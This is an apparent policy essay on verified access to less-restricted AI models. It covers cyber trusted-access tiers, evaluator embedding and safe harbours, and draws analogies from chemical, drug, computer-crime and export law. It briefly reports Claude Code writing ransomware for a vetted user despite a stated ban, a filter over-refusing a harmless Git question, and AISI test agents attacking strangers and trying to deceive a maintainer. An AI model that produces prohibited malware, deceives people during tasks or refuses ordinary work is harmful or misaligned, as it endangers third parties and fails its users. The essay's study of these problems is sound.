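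Logging is particularly awkward for researchers, because evaluators want to keep their test questions from the developer and security researchers want to keep unreported flaws to themselves. Wybitul adds that a system linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Customer-held logs would solve part of this, if developers offered them to evaluators and small research groups as well as to large companies. A research institute could keep its own records and open them to an agreed third party only after an alert. The developer would then never see the test questions, and the institute couldn't hide a warning about its own staff.

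## Checking who the user is and what the work is for

A developer that can't infer a user's purpose from their requests can ask for evidence, such as a passport, a professional certificate or a record of past work, before it loosens the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI do this for cybersecurity through trusted-access programmes, which reduce refusals for users whose identity and work the company has checked.

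### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
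| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most people who defend one need only Defense Access.

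In every tier, Anthropic bars mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bars any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule doesn't catch people who hide their intent. Members must normally let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without having their data stored when they work on their own systems.

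### An independent researcher and a testing firm

Suppose an independent researcher earns her living from bug bounties by looking for flaws in other companies' software. Claude keeps blocking her work, so she applies for Defense Access from a paid account. She provides a government-issued photo ID, describes her work and may have to take a live selfie. Her account needs a second login step, and she must replace any API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require a phishing-resistant login method and will stop accepting long-lived keys. If Anthropic approves her, the access covers only her.

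She can now use Claude to confirm that a flaw is real. To develop exploits she would need Red Team Access, which individuals can't get, so she considers registering a company. A testing firm can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without any of the accepted proofs needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Her one-person company wouldn't have two testers, but a CVE credit in the company's name might be enough. Anthropic says meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

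A penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to break into their systems, can pass review more easily if it holds an accreditation from an industry body such as CREST. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. Because of high demand, reviews are taking longer than the two-week target, but a firm that qualifies for the Defense Access tier can use it while it waits.

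Red Team Access covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use Claude on its clients' systems, the firm needs a second approval, which takes about a week. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may receive the finished report but not the model's raw output.

Anthropic can learn from these applications that a firm exists, has done this kind of work before and has a reputation to lose, but not whether a server's owner has agreed to a particular test. In-house red teams have to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but that is a promise about future tests. If an approved tester attacked a server without permission, the application wouldn't reveal it.

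### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of the programme in February. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has had two tiers since August. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, Daybreak Blue initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber guardrails that surround the model. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for confirming exploits and doing more advanced research.

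OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent of them, the Blue version of Sol to 2 per cent and the standard version to 1.5 per cent. Removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference, presumably because the model was still trained to refuse. Blue is meant for ordinary defensive work, and these figures don't show how often it helps with that. But a researcher who needs exploits could pass every check for Blue and still get a model that refuses nearly all such requests.

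OpenAI has since reduced refusals for Blue members who use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Its stronger model, Astra, keeps the standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, reports that these customers must meet extra identity and account-security requirements, and that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work.

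OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about how individuals log in. It requires them to use a physical security key and doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or computer. Members who turn off the required account security can lose their approval. OpenAI is also less open with people it rejects. Its support staff can't explain the checks behind a decision or override it. Anthropic publishes the kinds of evidence it accepts and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

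Both companies also let security firms use their models on behalf of clients. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps control of the model and agrees on the limits of each job with the client. The developer doesn't have to vet thousands of clients, but it depends on the partner to make sure each client owns the systems it wants tested.

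### Biology and AI safety research

Anthropic's programme keeps the biology safeguards on in all three tiers, so it wouldn't help a vaccine designer whose questions about viruses Claude refuses to answer. Hurel and colleagues noted in May 2026 that OpenAI's programme was also limited to cybersecurity and didn't cover other kinds of evaluation.

AI safety researchers would get little from Anthropic's programme unless their work involves hacking. It doesn't allow jailbreak researchers to attack Claude's safeguards, because the usual policy against unauthorised attempts still applies. Interpretability researchers need to see the model's internals, but the programme changes only what the model will answer. The evidence it requires is also poorly suited to them, because a penetration testing certificate doesn't show whether someone can be trusted with a model's activations.

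Researchers who need deeper access usually have to negotiate it with each developer. Hurel and colleagues describe decisions about access as ad hoc, with inconsistent security expectations and no shared international standard.

### What each check can detect

The cyber programmes combine several checks, and each detects something different.

| Check | What it can detect or prevent | How it can fail |
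|---|---|---|
| Identity | False names, and banned users who return | A thief uses a verified person's account, or a real person has bad intentions |
| Credentials | Applicants with no record in the field | A skilled criminal has them, or an honest newcomer doesn't |
| Stated purpose | Later activity that doesn't fit the description | The applicant lies consistently, or changes plans |
| Scope | Attacks on systems outside the agreed list | The developer never sees the list, or can't tell who owns a system |
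| Expiry | Use of forgotten accounts and old keys | The misuse happens before the end date |
| Revocation | Further misuse once someone notices | It comes after the first harm, and can hit honest users |

Anyone can lie about their purpose, but asking for it is still useful because it gives the developer more to compare the user's activity with. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's scheme to the checks banks make on customers. A bank verifies who a customer is, works out what normal activity looks like for that customer, and watches the riskier ones more closely. Similarly, if someone claims to defend a hospital's network and then spends a week probing foreign ministries, the developer has a reason to investigate.

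These checks do much less about a trusted insider. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he was one such insider, with real credentials, a legitimate purpose and two decades at the same laboratory. A red-team member who decides to sell exploits could also pass every check in the table until someone notices the sales. The same problem arises when a person's intentions change after approval, because the approval records what they planned when they applied. A key that expires every seven days limits what a thief can do with it, but an insider gets a new one.

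Even a trustworthy user's account can be stolen and misused. METR reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. But METR tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that same year, and a key to that model would probably have been much more valuable to a criminal.

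The risk of an account takeover grows with the number of approved users. If each account had a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others, a team with 75 accounts would have a 53 per cent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99^75), and a team with 25 would have a 22 per cent chance. The 1 per cent is invented, and accounts in the same firm aren't really independent, but the calculation shows why Anthropic might give its most dangerous tier the fewest accounts.

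### Favouring large institutions

The same calculation is a reason not to assume that large organisations are safer than individuals. Large organisations are easier to identify and have more to lose, but they also have more accounts to steal and more staff who might misuse their access. Both companies nevertheless give organisations access that an independent researcher can't get.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers' programmes also leave out many defenders. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos, started with 12 major technology firms. Fixing those firms' widely used software helps almost everyone, but government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. Mythos is also roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models, so a hospital could pass the checks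 and still be unable to afford much use of it.

The companies have tried to reach smaller defenders. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI first gave its more permissive model to a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteer-run and other open-source projects secure their software. Credits reduce the cost but don't help a researcher who lacks the right kind of employer.

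### RUSI's list of controls

Hurel and colleagues recommend other controls for outside evaluators besides vetting. They match technical measures, working procedures and contract terms to each risk. The table lists some of these controls.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure enclaves, no way to export files | Staff screening, session logs | Duty to destroy data |
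| Learning enough to build a similar model | Interfaces that allow only the agreed test | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on collecting outputs for distillation |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | Sealed environments for fine-tuning | Time limits on red-teaming | Agreement on how to disclose findings |
| Use of the model to cause real-world harm | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the work | Vetting of evaluators | Duty to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, safe harbour for good-faith research |
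| Accidental exposure of sensitive material | Tools that detect data leaving the system | Security training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Theft of login credentials | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access begins |
| Access that continues after it should have ended | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks, a checklist for departures | End dates in the contract |

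Most of the technical controls would work whatever the user intended. The control against real-world harm is the exception, because its access tiers still depend on knowing who the evaluator is and what they are doing. Beyond that vetting, the developer relies mainly on a contract, which it can enforce only after discovering a breach.

The list also has no controls against tampering with the model, although Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Some of the other measures, such as sealed fine-tuning environments and automatic expiry, would help, but a developer that followed the list row by row could fail to check whether an evaluator had left a backdoor.

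Developers and evaluators share responsibility for nearly all the procedures and contract terms. This suits an organisation like METR, which can train its staff and negotiate a contract. A lone researcher would struggle to meet the same standards. Better security could therefore strengthen the bias towards institutions, unless someone gives small groups a secure place to work.

### Complaints from vetted users

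In April 2026, Helton, who does red-team work, asked Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a common program for tracking changes to code. The request was harmless, but Anthropic's filter blocked it and pointed Helton to the verification programme. Anthropic approved Helton within a few days. It warned that some things, such as writing ransomware, would remain off limits, but Helton then got Claude Code to write ransomware.

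In one person's experience, the safeguards blocked ordinary work before approval and let through a prohibited task afterwards. This happened under the older, single-level programme, and Helton describes its vetting as not very robust. Anthropic has since separated defensive work from offensive work and asks for more evidence, but it still warns members that its filters may refuse work their tier allows.

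Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI says it corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It accepted the error as its own and apologised, but the affected members had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. A grace period or a quick appeal would be more useful than an apology to someone halfway through investigating a flaw.

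In late October 2026, OpenAI angered some Blue members by telling them that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers worried that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Matin told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Researchers who expect a developer to learn from their unpublished findings have a reason to avoid its programme, and some already prefer open-weight models for this kind of work.

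### Customers approved by the US government

In June 2026 the US government directly helped decide who could use new models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. There were roughly 20, which OpenAI didn't name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

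OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one without a law, a process or oversight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises a similar concern about access in general. It says a narrow group increasingly decides who gets access, on national-security grounds and on terms that nobody else can see.

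Earlier that month, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because, as the University of Surrey explains, it couldn't separate the foreign users the government's rule covered from domestic ones at short notice. The government didn't fully lift its controls until 1 July. Better identity checks would have spared American users, but the rule would still have treated a security team at a British hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service, because nationality is a poor guide to purpose.

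Governments do have information that developers lack. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that US officials have classified intelligence about attackers and know which systems essential services depend on. That is a good reason for Anthropic to consult them about Specialized Access, where the question is whether a team may attack a power grid. It's a much weaker reason to let officials choose a new model's first 20 customers without publishing any criteria. If they rejected an evaluator whose findings might embarrass the government, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the reason was security or politics.

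### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given a few outside institutions access that no trusted-access programme offers. Before this, an evaluator might get a model without safeguards but have little control over what it could publish. For example, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of the results.

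Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is also too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release couldn't have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model. An evaluator can't check these procedures by sending prompts.

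In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and independence from the company, which includes not holding its shares. The independence rule is meant to protect the evaluation from Anthropic's influence, whereas the background checks in the cyber programmes protect the public from applicants who might misuse the model.

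Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

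METR's first large report under this kind of access came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main point, though this is still better than having only Anthropic's own account.

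OpenAI's scheme is narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

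Critics compared these plans with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the scheme didn't meet the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

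OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The restriction is still serious, because an employee who wants to report a problem may not do so if the company will learn about the conversation first. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge what its report might have missed.

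### When the developer is the subject

Anthropic has little stake in the results of an approved penetration tester's work for a client, but it has a large stake in METR's findings and also decides whether METR gets access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

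METR could lose Anthropic's cooperation without going bankrupt. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's funders include private individuals, charities and government bodies, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

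Social ties are harder to avoid, because few people have the skills to evaluate these models and many of them know each other. Requiring evaluators to have no connection with AI companies might leave nobody competent to do the job. Disclosing ties and having evaluators wait before they can join the company would reduce the problem. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and these "cool off" periods.

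Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. An evaluator that expects to need access next year has a reason to soften its criticism this year, even if nobody asks it to. METR reported how much Anthropic had redacted, which is some evidence that it hasn't softened its criticism. But the public can't see the reports an evaluator decided not to write, and a less well-funded group might be more cautious.

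Developers could separate the decision about who is qualified from the decision about what to reveal. Anthropic already does something like this for penetration testers when it accepts a CREST accreditation or a CVE credit, which other organisations award. An outside body could similarly certify safety evaluators after checking their expertise, their finances and how well they protect sensitive material. Developers would then choose evaluators from its list, or object to one only for stated security reasons that a third party could review.

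Such a body would need to be independent of the companies and of any government that wanted particular results. It would also have to accept critics who don't work for an established institution, or it would repeat the bias of the cyber programmes. Certification alone wouldn't guarantee access, because a developer could still refuse everyone on the list.

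## Laws that turn on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bans soldiers from using it as a weapon of war. Officials who apply laws that depend on purpose can't see a person's purpose any better than an AI developer can, so they rely on facts they can check, such as how much of a chemical someone holds or whether a computer's owner agreed to a security test.

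### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a fixed list of banned substances. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work (such as industry, research and medicine), protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity (such as fuel), and law enforcement. The definition is broad so that it also covers toxic chemicals nobody has invented yet.

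Intention is hard to prove, so the treaty relies heavily on its condition on type and quantity. For example, police can't justify having nerve gas by saying they want it to capture escaped prisoners. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the OPCW, which enforces the treaty, calls this condition the "principle of consistency".

The treaty sets its strictest limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the traditional warfare agents. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. The rules for making them depend on the amount, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

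| Amount made | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Under 100 g a year in one laboratory | No declaration or inspection, if the work is for research or medicine |
| Up to 10 kg a year in one facility | Government approval, yearly declarations of quantities and purposes, inspections |
| More than that, within the one-tonne limit | A single approved facility per country, with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres, declarations and inspections |

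At the 10 kg facilities, OPCW inspectors check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. The declaration gives inspectors something to compare the quantities with, though it doesn't prove what the facility is for.

This method works badly when a permitted purpose is vague, as law enforcement is. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages. About 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the aerosol. Some governments maintained that the treaty allowed police to use such chemicals, which act on the central nervous system. In December 2021 the treaty's members decided that spraying them is inconsistent with law enforcement. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) notes that the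 safety margin can be very small, because an aerosol spreads unevenly and people react differently.

Russia voted against the decision. According to TASS, its envoy complained that there are about 10,000 such substances and that the decision doesn't specify which ones it bans. Crowley and Dando (2025), in *Development and use of riot control agents*, support the decision but want a definition and a list of examples. They also point out that police have no official guidance on how much tear gas is safe and legitimate. Without a recommended limit, an inspector can't use quantity to distinguish crowd control from the punishment of protesters in a confined space.

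A clear rule can also be hard to enforce. Crowley and Dando describe three visits to Ukraine in which the OPCW recorded evidence of repeated use of riot control agents, including tear gas grenades that drones had dropped on Ukrainian positions. Its reports didn't identify who was responsible.

### Research on illegal drugs

American drug law has its own Schedule I, unrelated to the treaty's. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that it covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, which people may possess only for federally approved studies. A chemist who weighs out a gram of such a drug commits a crime unless she is registered for that research.

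To register, she normally submits a protocol, a detailed plan of the research. eCFR's *Research protocols* requires it to include her qualifications, the purpose, the amount of each drug, the number and species of subjects, the doses, the location and the security arrangements. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sends the protocol to the FDA, the federal drug regulator, which has 21 days to review it if the research doesn't involve patients. If she later wants more of the drug or a different experiment, she has to ask again.

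The protocol turns a stated purpose into predictions about what the researcher will do. If the chemist plans to give small doses to 20 rats, an order for half a kilogram doesn't fit the plan. But a dishonest researcher could still appear to follow the plan while selling a little of what she was allowed to buy, so the rules also cover storage and records.

The main complaint is delay. The National Institute on Drug Abuse said in its 2021 testimony to Congress, *The Overdose Crisis*, that even experienced researchers found registration slow. Security could be expensive, officials gave inconsistent guidance, and some scientists avoided the work altogether. Many of the projects had already passed review by a funder and an ethics committee.

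The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) created a faster route in July 2025. A researcher whose project is funded by one of three federal departments, or has FDA clearance for a drug trial, can send the DEA a notice with the drug, the quantity and the grant or application number. Someone already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs may start 30 days later. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to register the applicant or begin refusal proceedings. Researchers may possess only the amounts stated in their notices. The DEA therefore relies on another agency's judgement of the purpose but keeps its own limit on quantity.

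So far this route exists mostly in the text of the law. Students for Sensible Drug Policy, an advocacy group that opposed the law's main provisions, reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that the government had missed a January deadline for the rules to implement it, and that members who tried to use the route got no help. No notice that the DEA (2026) listed between June and early November mentions such rules in its title.

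The same law permanently placed a class of fentanyl-like substances in Schedule I based on their chemical structure. NIDA had warned that such a class could cover thousands of compounds, including some that have no potential for abuse and might become overdose treatments. An AI filter that blocks every question about virology has a similar flaw, because it screens by subject rather than by danger.

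### Computer crime

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on computer crime, makes it an offence to break into a computer "without right". Article 6 also covers people who, without right, make, sell or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if they intend someone to use it for such a crime. It expressly excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A country may require that someone possess several such tools before possession becomes a crime, which is another use of quantity as evidence.

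Two people can therefore hold the same exploit, one legally and the other illegally. The best evidence of the difference is usually written permission from the system's owner, which police and courts can examine afterwards. The word "primarily" is hard to apply because a program that cracks passwords is equally useful to a burglar and an auditor. Germany's version of the law, adopted in 2007, discouraged legitimate work. Some programmers withdrew security tools or moved their projects abroad before the country's constitutional court held, two years later, that the law didn't reach ordinary dual-use tools.

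Permission also doesn't protect a researcher who finds a flaw in an online service without asking first to look for one. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, the researcher must try to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to improve security. Searching for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

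A prosecutor can judge much of this from what the researcher did after finding the flaw, such as whether they copied more data than they needed, whom they told, and whether they demanded money. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a state could still bring charges and the owner could sue. The word "solely" is also a problem for someone who hopes to earn a bounty or give a conference talk as well as fix the flaw.

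An owner's permission is easy to check partly because it doesn't depend on the user's purpose, but a rule based on permission alone can fail to cover people who misuse the access they were given. In a 2021 US Supreme Court case, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for his work. The court ruled six to three that he hadn't violated the federal computer-crime law, because the information was in a part of the system that he was allowed to enter. A similar rule for AI wouldn't cover a tester who had permission to query an unmitigated model and used it to help a criminal.

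### Exports of hacking tools

In 2013 the about 40 countries that coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict exports connected with "intrusion software". They were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The controls cover systems that create, deliver or command such software, and the technology for developing it.

Security researchers objected that they send the same kind of technical detail when they report a flaw to a foreign software company. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty, and the US government abandoned its first draft of a rule after heavy criticism. In 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to a cyberattack.

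The exemption for disclosure depends on who receives the information and what it is meant to be used for. It covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing the flaw with them. The American rule, in force since 2022, lets exporters send many of these items abroad without a licence, with tighter rules for some countries and government customers. Exporters do need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. The exporter makes that judgement first, and the Commerce Department can punish a bad one later.

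Checking the recipient works less well when the recipient lies or has more than one purpose. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. NSO said the software was for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but investigators later found it on the phones of journalists and activists. The US government put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021. The customers were government agencies with a legitimate use for the software, but export officials couldn't watch whom they targeted.

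### What these facts would reveal about AI users

Quantity is a good guide to purpose when a weapon needs much more material than research does. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts a laboratory below 100 grams, one ten-thousandth of the tonne a country may hold. Quantity is less useful for exploits and laboratory procedures, because a researcher and a criminal may each need only one. A limit on the number of answers would help more against distillation, which requires huge numbers of them. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks five times needs 5,000 runs, so a developer could reasonably ask why an evaluator's account had made two million requests.

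An approved protocol would transfer better to AI research. An evaluator could declare which model they want to test, which safeguards need to be off, how many runs they plan, which systems the model may attack and what will happen to the outputs. The developer or an independent monitor could then compare the logs with the plan. This check could be more complete than in a drug laboratory, where nobody records everything a scientist does.

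Speed would be a problem, though. The FDA has 21 days to review a protocol, while AISI and Apollo Research had just under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers also can't specify every attack in advance, because they use each result to plan the next attack. A developer could adapt the American fast route by accepting a funder's or university's review, letting work begin after a fixed period, and requiring new approval only when the tester wants deeper access or a more dangerous task. Researchers without an institution would need another way to get their plans reviewed.

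What someone does after finding a jailbreak is also useful evidence of their purpose, though like other behavioural evidence it comes late. Reporting the jailbreak promptly and keeping the harmful answers private suggests a different purpose from selling it, but a dishonest tester can report one jailbreak and hold back a better one.

### Who can give permission

A company can allow a tester to attack the company's server, because it bears most of the risk and can limit it. A developer can likewise allow someone to try to jailbreak its model. In both cases the permission authorises work the owner would otherwise forbid, and there is a document that shows the permission was given.

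Permission from one party to run a test doesn't cover other people the test might harm. When AISI's agents attacked strangers in July 2026, the developers had agreed to let AISI test their models with the classifiers off, but the open-source maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive hadn't agreed to anything. The same problem would affect more people in a test on a power grid, where the operator can consent but its customers would lose electricity if the test went wrong.

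This approach doesn't work for biological weapons. Nobody owns the population that an epidemic would threaten, so no one person or company can accept the risk on its behalf. A developer can waive its terms of service to let a tester ask an unmitigated model how to make a virus more transmissible, but it can't accept the risk for everyone else who would be in danger if the answer got out. The tester's consent wouldn't be enough either, because the tester is only one of the people at risk.

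Governments make decisions about dangerous pathogens on the public's behalf, as in the select agent rules. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Biological Weapons Convention also bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But bacteria multiply, so a small quantity is weaker evidence of purpose than it is for a chemical, and the treaty has no inspectorate.

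It therefore seems reasonable to let owners authorise ordinary hacking tests, but to require a public body to approve biology tests that could produce usable instructions. Government institutes such as AISI already have some of the necessary expertise. The public body should have to publish its criteria and hear appeals.

### Safe harbour for AI research

Many researchers study released models without an agreement with the developer. They may break the terms of service by testing whether a safeguard works. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could produce near-copies of film stills. A ban like this can end a project even if nobody sues.

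Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, proposed two voluntary commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practices for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close the researcher's account for that work. The legal promise alone would do little to help a researcher who has lost access to the model.

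A 2024 recommendation by the US Copyright Office on a related request supports that distinction. Researchers had asked for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could study AI models for bias and other faults. The office recommended against it, partly because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from the ban. For example, an exemption wouldn't have required a company to reopen an account it had closed.

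The most important condition in the 2024 proposal is that a company shouldn't decide at its "sole discretion" whether someone acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed this at the time. A developer whose product has just failed a test has a conflict of interest. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers instead, and someone who lost an account could appeal to a reviewer outside the company.

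Longpre and a larger group followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed rules of engagement for researchers and standard reports that would let a company quickly see which system is affected and how to reproduce the problem. They also wanted developers to run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a central body to pass reports on. A central body matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others, and a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the rest exposed.

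The EU's Code of Practice contains a narrower safe harbour, for independent evaluators to whom a signatory has given access after a model's release. The signatory promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, over their tests and published findings. In return, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
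- use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else.

They must also follow the signatory's published disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These conditions concern conduct, so a third party could check most of them from logs and correspondence. The protection doesn't cover a stranger who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account.

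Platform policies have started to fill that gap. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. A separate policy is useful because older safe harbours usually cover security flaws, and it isn't clear that a biased answer or a jailbreak counts as one. But each company has to opt in, and can authorise testing only of systems it controls.

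### Could misusers claim it?

One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals will call themselves researchers and could then use it as an excuse when a developer catches them. An espionage group has already claimed to be running defensive tests on Claude.

Supporters can reply that a safe harbour protects conduct and gives nobody access. It doesn't switch off a classifier, provide an unmitigated model or release weights. Someone who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account could have tried the same thing without the safe harbour. If they then use the answer to break into a hospital's network, they have violated the conditions and aren't protected, even if they call it research. The network's owner can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges, because a developer can't waive other people's rights.

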